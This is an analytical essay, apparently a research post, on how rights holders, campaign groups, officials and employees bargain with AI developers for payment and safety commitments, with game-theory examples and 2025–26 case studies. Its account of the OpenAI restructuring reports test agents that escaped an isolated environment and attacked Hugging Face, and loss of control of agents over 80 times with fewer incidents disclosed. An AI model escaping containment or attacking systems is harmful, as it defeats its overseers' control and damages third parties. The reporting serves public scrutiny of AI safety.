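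Smaller rights holders had to continue alone. The labels own recordings, while Koda, the Danish music rights society, represents songwriters and composers. Koda sued Suno in November 2025 over songs by Aqua, MØ and others. A week later the German society GEMA won its case against OpenAI over song lyrics, and Koda's legal director said the ruling supported Koda's position. Other societies can cite the court's reasoning too. OpenAI has appealed, according to Taylor Wessing's *AI & Copyright Case Tracker*, so the ruling could be reversed.

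### A plan with no answer to defection

Vincent, Prewitt and Li propose trusted organisations that would bargain with AI companies for whole industries, beyond news alone, and for communities of ordinary users. Members would pool their information in joint ventures, and their representatives would negotiate payment, how developers may use the information and what developers must report. They consider the fear of antitrust law perhaps the most basic obstacle. They also ask for technical tools, including secure ways to hold and inspect data and better estimates of its value.

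Their plan addresses scraping: it would have members release their work in ways that stop developers from training on it without negotiating. But it has no rule for members who negotiate alone, such as a fine, an exclusive mandate or a waiting period. Giving power to a representative would prevent separate deals only if members gave up the power to make their own, and DPCMO's early statutes left members that power.

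Better estimates of value could even make defection more likely. A developer could justify paying each publisher very little by citing an accurate estimate of what one archive adds to all the others, which is only $10 million in the three-archive example. The publisher with the most valuable archive could use the same tools to find out how much more it would earn by leaving. The estimates would help the coalition only if its members had already agreed to stay and decided how to share the money.

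## How bargaining for safety commitments differs from bargaining for money

A newspaper that stays out of a licensing deal gets no money from it, but the outside testing that the five campaign groups wanted would protect even a group that had taken the developer's money and left. Economists call such a benefit a public good because its supplier cannot keep anyone from enjoying it, and one person's use does not reduce what is available to others.

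A member gives up much less by settling when the coalition wants a safety commitment than when it wants money. Suppose winning is worth $10 million to each of ten members. The coalition has a 50% chance of winning, and each departure lowers that chance by five percentage points. If the coalition wants money, a member that settles alone gives up its own share, worth $5 million on average. If it wants a safety commitment, the settler still benefits when the other nine win, so it gives up only 5% of $10 million, or $500,000. A member that is sure the others will win without it expects to lose nothing.

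These figures apply if each member cares only about its own benefit. A campaign group that exists to protect the public should also count the other nine members' losses if it leaves. The total loss is then 5% of $100 million, or $5 million, so a selfless group would cost as much to buy off as a newspaper. It may still leave if it thinks a grant would let it do more than $5 million worth of good elsewhere.

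Because a safety commitment is a public good, coalition members have no payment to divide and so avoid the disputes over shares that trouble patent pools. An early settler also needs no most-favoured-nation clause, because it will benefit from any better commitment that the others win. The members do still have to agree on which commitment to ask for.

### What an early settler gets for itself

A group would get the safety commitment no matter who signed for it, so it must have another reason to sign separately. It may want funding, early access to new models, a seat on an advisory board, or credit for the deal. These can help the group do its work as well as flatter it. For example, a researcher who can examine a model before release may find faults that outsiders would miss. But the developer can withdraw access or a seat at any time, so the group has a reason to stay polite long after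 signing.

Pressure from the remaining members increases these rewards. *Extending Nonmarket Strategy* combines a formal model with an online experiment in which companies could work with a cooperative activist to avoid being targeted by a confrontational one. The more harm the confrontational activist could do, the more the companies offered the cooperative one. A group that settles with a developer is partly selling protection from a campaign that other groups pay for, so the harder those groups press, the more it can gain by leaving them.

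### Promises that can change

When a developer agrees to pay $20 million for a licence, both sides know what it owes, and a court can make it pay. A safety commitment can be too vague to enforce. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* argues that OpenAI's policy on severe risks "isn't much of a commitment", because OpenAI did not specify how sure it must be that its safeguards work. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* finds that DeepMind's equivalent policy still relies on the company's internal judgement, with limited accountability to outsiders.

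A developer can also weaken a commitment later. As GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains, Anthropic promised in 2023 to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. It dropped that promise in February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who said it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

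People still disagree about what Anthropic had promised. One critic wrote in a discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that employees had never told him the pledge depended on other companies, and that Anthropic could have put such a condition in the policy. The blogger Mowshowitz concluded in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic now offers "no commitments, only statements of intent", though he preferred this to pretending that the old system worked. A coalition that had ended its campaign in return for the 2023 pledge would have had little recourse, because Anthropic had made the pledge in its own policy, not in a contract.

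Anthropic says it made the change because safety depends on every developer. If one paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July, therefore separates what the company will do regardless of its rivals from what it will do only in certain situations. These situations involve "highly capable" models, roughly those that could replace its researchers or dramatically speed up AI progress.

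| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close | To delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, for as long as it thinks it has a significant lead |
| Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make that argument | To match or exceed those competitors' safeguards, delaying until it does |
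| A competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |
| A competitor is close behind and careless | No promise to delay, though it "would strongly consider" pausing |

The last row combines the gap between the first two promises with Anthropic's general statement about other cases. A coalition would probably most want a delay when several developers are close together, and in that situation one careless competitor is enough to leave the coalition without a promise.

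The other two leading developers have their own conditions. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) calls the safety of advanced models "a global public good" and says that some safeguards protect society only if all relevant organisations provide similar protection. When DeepMind decides whether the risk of misuse is acceptable, it may consider the safeguards on other publicly available models. It reasons that releasing its own model probably adds little risk if equally capable models have few safeguards.

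OpenAI writes in *Updating our Preparedness Framework* that it "may adjust our requirements" if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first confirm that the risks had changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards at a more protective level. In August, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company was revising the framework, but OpenAI's *Path to Astra* shows that the company was still applying it in September.

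OpenAI's and DeepMind's clauses allow them to weaken their safeguards when a rival's are weak, while the second row of Anthropic's table requires it to strengthen its safeguards when every rival's are strong. If all the developers had promised to match the strongest safeguards among them, one developer's improvement would spread to the rest. Under clauses that allow weaker safeguards, one careless release could lead other developers to weaken theirs.

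A coalition has less reason to accept a condition about rivals on a promise to test or disclose than on a promise to hold a model back. If one developer lets outsiders test its models and publishes the results, the public learns about those models whatever its rivals do. But if one developer refuses to help customers design a pathogen, those customers can turn to a developer that will, so the refusal achieves much less alone.

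When promises depend on what rivals do, each developer's agreement is also worth more to the coalition if other developers have already agreed. Suppose a promise applies only if all five rivals take similar measures, and each is 80% likely to do so, independently of the others. The promise has about a 33% chance of applying. If four rivals are already certain to take the measures, winning over the fifth raises the chance from 80% to 100%.

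Developers sometimes do more than they have promised. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models at the end of November 2026 so that its safety and security measures could keep up. But a developer can end a voluntary pause whenever it chooses.

### The case against settling early for a weak commitment

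When one member of a coalition accepts a weak safety commitment and the others think it should have waited for a stronger one, their complaint usually has four steps.

1. The deal lets the developer claim that it has solved the problem.
2. Lawmakers and journalists then lose interest.
3. The remaining members become less likely to win anything more.
4. The coalition loses more than the weak commitment is worth.

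Developers and their allies do make such claims. In September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a one-page voluntary accord at the White House that calls for outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, announced that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for AI safety (Basu 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, also signed, but told reporters that the accord was only "a start".

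Amodei's remark suggests one reply to the complaint, which is that an early settler can contradict the claim in public. Critics can also check whether the developer has kept its word. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) used public evidence to score 16 companies on 30 indicators each of whether they had kept promises first made in 2023. It also notes that a public commitment can make a company appear to be taking significant action when it has changed nothing. But the scores came out two years after the first promises, while a developer can claim success on the day it signs.

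Experiments on environmental rules support the idea that people then lose interest. In *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2017) told voters, environmental activists and government officials about companies' voluntary programmes. Fairly modest programmes reduced all three groups' support for strict regulation, but only when nearly every company in the industry had joined. If the same holds for AI, a deal between one campaign group and one developer should do little to weaken support for regulation, while an accord that nearly all the leading developers sign could weaken it a lot. The experiments did not involve AI or measure press coverage.

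Egorov and Harstad (2017) modelled companies that face both activists and a government. If no regulator is active, companies regulate themselves to prevent or end boycotts, which helps the activists and harms the companies. When a regulator is active, companies do so to prevent government regulation, which helps them and harms the activists. A weak commitment should therefore do the most harm when a strong law is close to passing, which is also when a developer has the most reason to offer such a commitment.

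Other evidence suggests that a deal can increase interest in a law. Two studies in *Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance* found that when companies announce a change in their practices, public support for a law requiring that change can rise, depending on people's politics. One explanation is that the announcement draws attention to the problem. Because such a law would require only what the companies had already announced, the finding gives a coalition some hope of turning a weak commitment into a weak law, but little evidence about its chances of winning a stronger one.

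Early settlers often reply that a weak commitment can be strengthened later. GovAI notes that laws in California, New York and the European Union built on developers' voluntary frameworks. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* also recommends starting with safeguards that everyone can accept and adding stronger rules as AI improves. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes how commitments can spread without any law. Amodei asks recruits who chose Anthropic for a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down why, and reports that those companies soon become more interested in the practice.

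A floor on safety helps only if nobody can lower it and it leaves room for stronger commitments. Anthropic lowered its own floor when it dropped the 2023 pledge. A law is harder to weaken, but it can block stronger rules. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) objected to Anthropic's leaked draft of a federal bill partly because it would have overridden so many state laws that it was not clearly better than passing nothing. A coalition that accepted such a bill could also no longer threaten to seek better rules from the states.

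### Do radical groups help moderate ones?

The remaining members may still help the early settler, and perhaps the cause. Sociologists call the more extreme part of a movement its radical flank. A radical flank might make moderate groups look reasonable by comparison, or it might discredit the whole movement. It is hard to tell from historical cases which effect it has, because a group may turn to radical tactics precisely when a moderate rival is gaining support.

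*Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) reports two online experiments with 2,772 participants. Each participant read about two groups in the same movement. The first group had a moderate or radical agenda and used moderate or radical tactics. The second group was moderate, and its description was the same for everyone. In the first experiment, on animal rights, the radical tactics included dousing meat trucks with blood. In the second experiment, on climate change, they included damaging fossil fuel companies' property and throwing stones at employees' cars.

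| Average support for the moderate group | First group used moderate tactics | First group used radical tactics |
|---|---|---|
| Animal rights experiment | 5.01 | 5.25 |
| Climate experiment (different scale) | 69.31 | 73.15 |

The differences are statistically significant but small, about a seventh of a standard deviation in each experiment. People in the climate experiment were also somewhat more willing to sign the moderate group's petition or attend its events. But support for the radical group itself fell from 3.94 to 2.99 in the animal rights experiment. Support for the wider cause did not fall in either experiment.

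A radical agenda had no significant effect on support for the moderate group. When a coalition splits over a weak commitment, the remaining members usually differ from the early settler in their demands, not in their willingness to damage property. These results suggest that their larger demands alone would not make the settler more popular.

Simpson and colleagues acknowledge that their design favoured the effect, because participants read about the two groups in quick succession and could easily contrast them. They also did not test what happens when opponents describe a whole movement as extremists, which a developer could do to a coalition. They measured public support, which may not lead to concessions. The offers in *Extending Nonmarket Strategy* are closer to concessions, but they depended on the harm the confrontational activist could do, so they would shrink if that activist settled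 too.

### Thirty points now or a chance of a hundred

A deal may be worth taking even if it reduces the chance of winning more. Suppose a coalition wants a commitment worth 100 points and the developer offers one worth 30. If the coalition accepts, it keeps a 10% chance of winning the other 70 later, so accepting is worth 30 + 0.1 × 70 = 37 points. If holding out wins either the full commitment or nothing, it is better only when the chance of winning the full commitment is above 37%.

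The objections change this threshold, and some change it a great deal.

| Assumption | Holding on is better if the chance of winning everything exceeds |
|---|---|
| The original example | 37% |
| Accepting ends any chance of more | 30% |
| The weak commitment is a good floor, leaving a 40% chance of the rest | 58% |
| The developer is as likely as not to drop the weak commitment later | 22% |
| If holding on fails, there is a 50% chance of getting the weak commitment anyway | 26% |
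| Anything won later comes too late to have more than half its value | 67% |

Delay reduces the value of safety commitments much more than it usually reduces the value of money. A publisher that wins its lawsuit in three years can collect damages for the past, but a promise to test models cannot help with those the developer has already released. A group that expects dangerous models next year should accept offers that a group expecting them in ten years would refuse.

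Members can therefore disagree without any of them acting in bad faith. Suppose five groups accept the 37-point calculation but put the chance of winning everything at 20%, 30%, 35%, 45% and 60%. The first three should want to accept and the other two to hold on. A majority would vote to accept, but the groups' average estimate is 38%, one point above the level at which holding on becomes the better choice.

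In a dispute over money, the two optimists could let the others settle and pursue their own claims. In bargaining for safety commitments, if the three pessimists' deal cuts the chance of winning the rest to 10%, the optimists get the 37 points too, whether they want them or not. The group that estimated 60% thinks the deal left everyone 23 points worse off, while the group that estimated 20% thinks it left everyone 17 points better off.

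If any member can accept on its own, the most pessimistic one decides for all. Suppose the true chance of winning everything is 50%, high enough that the coalition should hold out, but each member has a 10% chance of wrongly estimating it below 37% and accepting. With ten members estimating independently, the chance that at least one accepts by mistake is about 65%. Larger coalitions can press harder, but they are also more likely to include someone who honestly thinks the offer is good enough.

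Groups may also value the same offer differently. A group that works on children's safety might value a promise about teenage users at 80 of its 100 points, so it should hold out only if the chance of winning everything is above 82%. A group that fears losing control of AI systems might value the same promise at 5 points, so it should hold out if that chance is above 14.5%.

Private rewards make it hard to tell honest disagreement from a bribe. A group that puts the chance at 35% would accept the original offer without a grant. A group that puts it at 40% would accept only if the developer added a grant that the group considered worth more than three points. If both groups received grants and signed, they could give the same reasons, and the remaining members could not tell which group the money had persuaded.

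## Coalitions that sought safety commitments from AI developers

State officials, children's advocates, employees and nonprofits pressed AI developers for safety commitments in 2025 and 2026. Some settled while others were still pressing. In two of these disputes, officials or lawmakers were negotiating with several developers at once and could play them off against one another.

### OpenAI's restructuring

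Lévesque points out in *Public Good or Private Gain?* (2026) that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all promise to benefit humanity. But OpenAI began as a charity, so state attorneys general had a power over it that they lacked over the other two. Delaware's attorney general represents the beneficiaries of charities, and the Delaware Department of Justice considers OpenAI's beneficiaries to be "all of humanity".

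Kathy Jennings of Delaware opened her review in October 2024, after OpenAI proposed to end the nonprofit's oversight of its for-profit business, and Rob Bonta of California also investigated. Two campaigns urged both to act. Not For Private Gain wanted the nonprofit to keep control. EyesOnOpenAI, an alliance of more than 50 labour, philanthropic and civic groups, wanted this too, and wanted to protect the charity's assets. In August 2025 the two campaigns and The Midas Project organised an open letter demanding more transparency. More than 100 people and groups signed it, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, according to Encode (2025), an advocacy group.

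The campaigners could embarrass OpenAI, but their threat depended mostly on what Jennings and Bonta, the two officials who could take it to court, decided to do. In a letter to Bonta in May 2025, OpenAI (2025) insisted that it was complying with the law and that many of the legal arguments against it would "collapse under a fair account of the facts". But that year it dropped its first plan and agreed to leave the nonprofit in charge.

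Bonta and Jennings both settled in October 2025. Bonta's terms appear in the California Attorney General's Office's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025). Like Jennings, he secured the nonprofit's control, safety decisions based only on the mission, and a safety committee that can halt releases. He also obtained terms that Jennings did not list. Senior managers must be available to meet his office every quarter, and the for-profit company must publish an annual report on its mission. The nonprofit must give him 21 days' notice before it consents to a change of control or mission, and must pay for any experts he hires to review the change.

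OpenAI also promised to keep its headquarters in California. This is the kind of private reward that can tempt an early settler, since it does nothing for people elsewhere whom OpenAI's models might harm. Bonta listed it beside safety and the protection of charitable assets in *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan* (California Attorney General's Office, 2025).

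In return, Bonta agreed only not to object to the restructuring. He reserved all his other rights, and his promise depended on OpenAI having given him accurate information. A San Francisco court can settle disputes over the memorandum, and neither side can end it without the other's written consent. Bonta therefore has a much firmer promise than a coalition would have had from the pledge Anthropic wrote into its own policy in 2023 and later dropped.

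Some of the terms are weaker than they look. The nonprofit keeps control only while it holds a special class of shares, and its own board may give them up. Bonta would get notice of that, but the memorandum gives him no veto. OpenAI promised to "continue to undertake measures to mitigate risks to teens" without specifying the measures. The safety committee already had its powers before the deal, so the officials only preserved them.

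Critics objected within days. Experts and advocates told CalMatters (2025) that the for-profit company could still end up making the decisions in many ways, while Jennings thought she had secured the "primacy" of safety. The two sides were partly measuring the deal against different starting points. The officials won a lot compared with OpenAI's first plan, which would have ended the nonprofit's oversight, but the public lost compared with OpenAI's earlier structure, which capped investors' profits and gave the nonprofit fuller control.

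### The deal a year later

Not For Private Gain (2026) reviewed the results in September and still called the restructuring "a major loss for the public". Its main concern was a cyberattack that OpenAI had disclosed in July. AI agents that the company was testing had escaped an isolated environment, and about 700 of them had attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. On 27 June, OpenAI's staff had linked suspicious activity to the test but advised that stopping it "was not required". After the agents crashed a server on 4 July, the company patched it and resumed the tests three days later.

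OpenAI's directors may consider only the mission in decisions like these. The review found no public evidence about whether the safety committee knew of the earlier warning signs.

In October a website called *OpenAI Report Card* graded OpenAI on the deal. EyesOnOpenAI probably wrote it. The site cites a May 2026 letter to Bonta as its own. The letter's complaint was that the board "does not have sufficient safeguards to preserve independent oversight". The Economic Security Project's *EyesOnOpenAI Coalition* (2026) announced a letter from EyesOnOpenAI to Bonta that month in almost the same words. The site also treats Not For Private Gain as a separate group, so that group probably didn't write the report card.

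| What OpenAI promised | What critics said in autumn 2026 | Evidence on the other side |
|---|---|---|
| To consider only the mission in safety decisions | Not For Private Gain: the attack raises doubts, and OpenAI has not said which decisions the rule covers | OpenAI says it has strengthened its safeguards since the attack |
| To keep a safety committee that can halt releases | Not For Private Gain: the members are part-time, with no public sign of dedicated staff | The committee's chair testified that it had formally requested two delays and met no resistance |
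| To have a second director who sits only on the nonprofit's board | *OpenAI Report Card*: the bare minimum, since nine of the 11 directors still sit on both boards | OpenAI appointed the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano in September, before the deadline |
| To publish a yearly report on its mission | Not For Private Gain: the first should explain what the safety committee did about the attack | The first report was not due until about a year after the deal |

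Two of the report card's criticisms go too far. One is that OpenAI removed safety from its mission. Fortune (2026) found that the word "safely" had disappeared from the mission statement in a tax filing. But the memorandum ties OpenAI to the mission in the nonprofit's certificate of incorporation, which a tax filing can't amend.

The memorandum requires the for-profit company to give the nonprofit whatever staff and resources it reasonably needs, and the nonprofit's board decides if the two disagree. The report card is also wrong to describe staffing the safety committee as a specific duty. If the committee lacks staff, the nonprofit's directors could probably fix this themselves, though most of them also sit on the for-profit's board.

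Not For Private Gain's complaint about OpenAI's safety policies is stronger. In May 2026 OpenAI published a second, narrower framework to comply with laws in California and the European Union. Under the older framework, OpenAI works with outsiders to test its models, but under the newer one it "may solicit and obtain input". The newer framework makes the weaker promise, yet it is the one California can penalise OpenAI for breaking.

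### Pressure after the settlement

The campaigners kept pressing, but they had lost their best threat, because Bonta and Jennings could no longer hold up the plan in return for better terms once they had agreed not to object and OpenAI had restructured. In May 2026 EyesOnOpenAI asked Bonta to revisit the deal and commission an independent valuation of the nonprofit's assets. It also asked him to investigate a contract with the chip company Cerebras, according to Russell in *OpenAI skeptics ask Calif. AG Bonta to investigate execs' ties*. The report card puts the contract at $20 billion and notes that OpenAI's chief executive, its president and another director personally held shares in Cerebras. In July a member of the coalition took the campaign to the federal stock market regulator, as Bracy describes in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status*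 (2026).

The campaigners also gained from other people's efforts. Much of their evidence, including the testimony about the two delays, came out at the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, a case they did not have to pay for. The settlement gave them deadlines and promises to check the company against.

Other states had made no concessions. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Probed by Coalition of State Attorneys General* (2026) reported in June that a group of them was investigating the company. After the attack, Iowa and 14 other states told OpenAI to stop the tests that led to it until the company could show they would be run safely, according to the Iowa Attorney General's Office (2026). By November, at least eight states were also suing over ChatGPT's alleged harm to its users.

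Bonta turned against OpenAI too. He served a subpoena at the end of September (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026) and sued on 16 November. His office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses OpenAI of testing models without proper oversight when it knew they were dangerous, and of stonewalling the investigation by answering subpoenas with blog posts, public information and redacted messages. The quarterly meetings he had negotiated evidently did not give him all the information he wanted.

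Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents. California Attorney General Rob Bonta wants court orders that would change OpenAI's practices, any profits from those practices, and penalties of $2,500 per violation from each of the nonprofit and the for-profit company. Even 1,000 violations would cost them only $5 million together, so the orders probably matter much more than the fines.

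Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the suit appears to single out the company over a problem every major AI lab has identified. The spokesperson added that OpenAI had published detailed reports on the attack and would keep working with Bonta's office.

Bonta could sue because he had given up so little in his settlement. He is relying on California's general laws against unfair business practices and public nuisances, which he could have used with or without signing the memorandum. An early settler that gives up one objection but keeps its other powers can challenge the developer again later, though it may need a new scandal to do so.

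Nobody can know whether Bonta and Jennings would have won more by holding out. In the opioid litigation, Washington State refused the distributors' joint offer and won a larger settlement, which gives some idea of what the other states gave up. Bonta and Jennings, the two officials with power over the restructuring, settled within a day of each other, so there is no holdout to compare them with. The safety committee already had the power to ask for the two delays, so nobody can tell whether it would have done so without the deal.

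### Ballot measures and Adam's Law

Common Sense Media had threatened to ask California voters to approve strict rules on children's chatbots, but it settled with OpenAI in January 2026. The two merged their rival ballot measures, and Common Sense gave up some of its strictest proposals.

The deal did not satisfy the remaining members. In March the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) and other groups asked OpenAI to withdraw the measure. EPIC (2026) called the protections too narrow and objected that the measure would limit families' ability to sue. At least seven families had already sued OpenAI over suicides and psychiatric hospitalisations of teenagers. The groups also thought letting the company write the rules would set a dangerous precedent.

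OpenAI meanwhile used its deal with Common Sense to recruit other groups. A blog post by the software company Mysterium VPN, summarising reporting by the San Francisco Standard, describes a coalition that OpenAI funded entirely and to which it pledged $10 million. Emails to child-safety groups called the measure "sponsored by Common Sense", and the coalition's homepage did not mention OpenAI. Two of the 14 groups on the coalition's list resigned when they learned of OpenAI's role, and another learned of it from a reporter.

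This account is second-hand, but it suggests how useful an early settler's name can be to a developer. Groups that would have ignored an invitation from OpenAI might accept one that appeared to come from a children's charity. A coalition member negotiating a separate deal could therefore insist on approving any use of its name.

California's legislature then passed its own law, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 10 September 2026. Adam's Law is named after Adam Raine, a Californian teenager who killed himself in 2025 after ChatGPT allegedly coached him. According to *California's new 'Adam's Law' on chatbots shows OpenAI's strategy shift* (Forlini, 2026), its main terms require chatbot companies to provide crisis support, age verification and parental controls, limit targeted advertising to children, and set up a way to report incidents. Companies are liable if they fail to take reasonable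 measures against harmful output, including material that encourages self-harm, romantic roleplay and emotional manipulation.

On liability, the law seems closer to what the remaining groups wanted than to the ballot measure they opposed. They had complained that the measure would protect OpenAI from lawsuits, while the law adds a new ground for holding chatbot companies responsible. The groups may not have caused the change, since families were already suing and Raine's death had separately put pressure on legislators.

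The developers also negotiated over the law. An OpenAI executive worked with the law's three sponsors, in talks that sometimes became heated. OpenAI told Fortune that Anthropic, Google, Meta and Amazon were "equally involved", each with its own arguments. Anthropic avoided being covered by the law because it does not allow users under 18.

Anthropic's exemption resembles a separate deal with the legislature. Exempting a company that already bars minors does children little harm, provided the company really keeps them out, and it gives the company less reason to fight the bill. If legislators can find a minor concession for each developer, they may end up with few opponents. The developers would have been harder to divide if they had insisted on a single set of changes, but they sell different products and had different objections.

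OpenAI supported the final bill, although in 2025 it had favoured a national approach and one of its executives had sympathised with a ban on state AI laws. In August 2026 it asked California to strengthen SB 53, an AI safety law it had once opposed. *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI wanted the law to cover models still in training, because the attack on Hugging Face had not triggered any duty to disclose it. OpenAI proposed covering only incidents in which a model could get past another organisation's security and expose confidential information.

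OpenAI may have changed its strategy because its deal with Common Sense had already committed it to some regulation of chatbots, or because it expected regulation anyway and preferred to influence it. Either reason would have led it to support Adam's Law publicly. The two are hard to tell apart because there is no similar state where Common Sense refused to merge its measure.

### Letters from staff

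In early 2026 the US Defense Department was pressing AI developers to relax their limits on military use. Anthropic refused to let its models be used for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. The department could threaten Anthropic with the loss of government business and turn to its competitors. Employees of Google and OpenAI responded with an open letter, *We Will Not Be Divided*, which urged their own companies to refuse the same demands.

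The developers formed the coalition here, and the government was trying to split them. The employees argued that the government was relying on each company's fear that the other would give in, and that this could work only while they did not know where the others stood. This is the reasoning of the stag hunt, a game in which reassurance can be enough to keep everyone cooperating.

But the companies may have been in a prisoner's dilemma. A developer that accepts when its rivals refuse can win all the work, so knowing that they will refuse makes accepting more attractive. OpenAI signed a contract with the Pentagon and said that the terms kept limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons, while Catherine Bracy of EyesOnOpenAI described its government deals as producing "autonomous killing machines and mass surveillance systems". Google also made a deal, despite a protest letter from its staff.

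Employees could use the letter to tell the executives what they wanted, but not to bind them. The letter might still have made the contracts stricter or delayed them. To find out, one would have to know what the companies would have signed without it.

In July, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed another open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. A single employer can always reply that its competitors would carry on, and the signatories avoided this problem by addressing the government. They also gave up some leverage, since employees can stop work at their own company but cannot strike against the government's AI policy.

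The letter led to no settlement because the other side had made no offer. In September Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for a slowdown, and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind backed him. The employees may have made it easier for them to do so. But OpenAI had disclosed the attack on Hugging Face a week before the letter appeared, and that alone could have changed the executives' minds.

Employees can also strengthen another party's threat. California's complaint against OpenAI quotes current and former staff who warned of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". Attorney General Bonta can use such warnings in court even if the employees would never strike.

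### The union campaign at DeepMind

Google DeepMind's London staff can threaten Google more directly, because they can withhold their research. Google has not reached a settlement on any of their demands about military work and ethics, and the staff have not yet voted on union representation.

Google's proposed change to its lifelong ban on disparaging the company shows how an employer can make a concession without a deal. Staff would be free to criticise Google whether or not they supported the union. Some might then see less need for a union, as workers at non-union car plants might have when their employers raised pay after the 2023 strikes. The change could equally persuade others that organising works.

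A successful vote would prevent the company from making separate deals with individual staff on the subjects the union bargains over. If Google is right that those subjects do not include military contracts, a union would still give employees an organisation and a strike fund, but the success of the ethics demands would depend on how many researchers were willing to stop work.

### Four nonprofits against five developers

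On 12 November 2026, four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and Elon Musk's SpaceXSI to stop the development of advanced AI systems that they say spread bioweapons and cyberattacks. Public Citizen's *Coalition of Nonprofits Files Landmark Lawsuit to Stop Development of Advanced AI* (2026) names the plaintiffs as the consumer advocacy group Public Citizen, the Irreplaceable Education Fund, Heat Initiative and The Alliance for Secure AI. Their leverage is the threat of a court order, and the case is only a few weeks old.

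Suing all five developers together has an advantage over bargaining with one. The developers' safety policies make allowances for what rivals do, and a developer that agreed to stop alone would fall behind the others. A court order against all five would remove much of that problem, although companies outside the case, including Chinese ones, could continue.

If any one of the nonprofits could still win an order to stop development after the others had settled, they are complements, because the developer must settle with all of them to get legal peace. But if they share a legal bill that none could afford alone, the developer might end the case by settling with two or three, as in the example of the ten authors. Public Citizen litigates regularly, which should make it harder to force out in this way.

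The plaintiffs also have different interests. Heat Initiative campaigns for children's safety online, so a strong commitment on young users might be worth more to it than to a group worried about bioweapons. A developer could offer that commitment if Heat Initiative withdrew from the case. Heat Initiative would then face the same choice Common Sense did. If it accepted, the other three plaintiffs could reasonably ask whether it had won something for children or only made the remaining case look weaker.

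One of the five developers could also settle with all four nonprofits, for example by accepting outside testing, while its competitors kept fighting. The nonprofits could then use the settlement as a precedent, much as the car workers' union used its settlement with Ford. But a developer that expects to win in court has no reason to settle first, and one that fears losing would want its competitors bound by the same terms.

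Bonta, who had settled with OpenAI before, sued the company four days later. The nonprofits had not settled with it, but comparing the two suits won't show whether settling early helped or hurt, even if one succeeds and the other fails. Bonta has powers of investigation that the nonprofits lack, and he is suing one developer over a particular attack, while they are trying to stop five from building a whole class of systems.

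## Rules that keep a coalition together

Unlike the staff of an American company, the four nonprofits suing five AI developers cannot elect a representative whose decisions bind them all. They can write rules for themselves, but each rule available to such a coalition blocks only some of the ways a developer can divide it.

### A pledge that binds once enough others sign

An assurance contract is a promise that takes effect only if enough people make it. Bagnoli and Lipman (1989), in *Provision of Public Goods*, studied one for a streetlight. Neighbours each give what they like, and a collector buys the light if the gifts cover its cost and returns the money if they don't. Two neighbours might each value a $100 light at $60. If each expects the other to give nothing, neither will pay $100 alone, and they won't get the light. But neither would sensibly give more than $60, so each can work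 out that a gift below $40 will never buy the light. Bagnoli and Lipman showed that once people rule out such pointless gifts, they always buy a light that is worth more than it costs. The proof assumes that everyone knows what the light is worth to everyone else.

Tabarrok (1998), in *The private provision of public goods via dominant assurance contracts*, doubted that an agreement that takes effect only if everyone joins would hold up among large numbers of people with imperfect knowledge. He imagined a town that must build a dike to stop a flood. If the mayor starts work only when everyone has agreed to help, nobody wastes effort on half a dike and nobody can leave the work to others. But a resident who expects the neighbours to refuse loses nothing by refusing too. Tabarrok's remedy, the dominant assurance contract, pays a bonus to everyone who signed if too few people sign.

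The same logic applies to the five groups that want outside testing of a developer's models. The testing is worth $10 million to each group. Suppose the campaign costs each member $1 million and needs at least four members.

| What one group does (payoffs in $ million) | Fewer than three others join | Exactly three others join | All four others join |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays out | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Joins without a pledge | −1 | 9 | 9 |
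| Joins under a pledge that binds at four | 0 | 9 | 9 |
| Joins under the same pledge, with a $50,000 bonus if it fails | 0.05 | 9 | 9 |

The pledge removes the risk of paying for a campaign that is too small to work. The bonus makes joining better than staying out whenever too few others have joined, so the groups can no longer get stuck with nobody signing. Four groups will sign and the fifth will free ride. Requiring all five to sign would stop the free riding, but then any one group could block the pledge.

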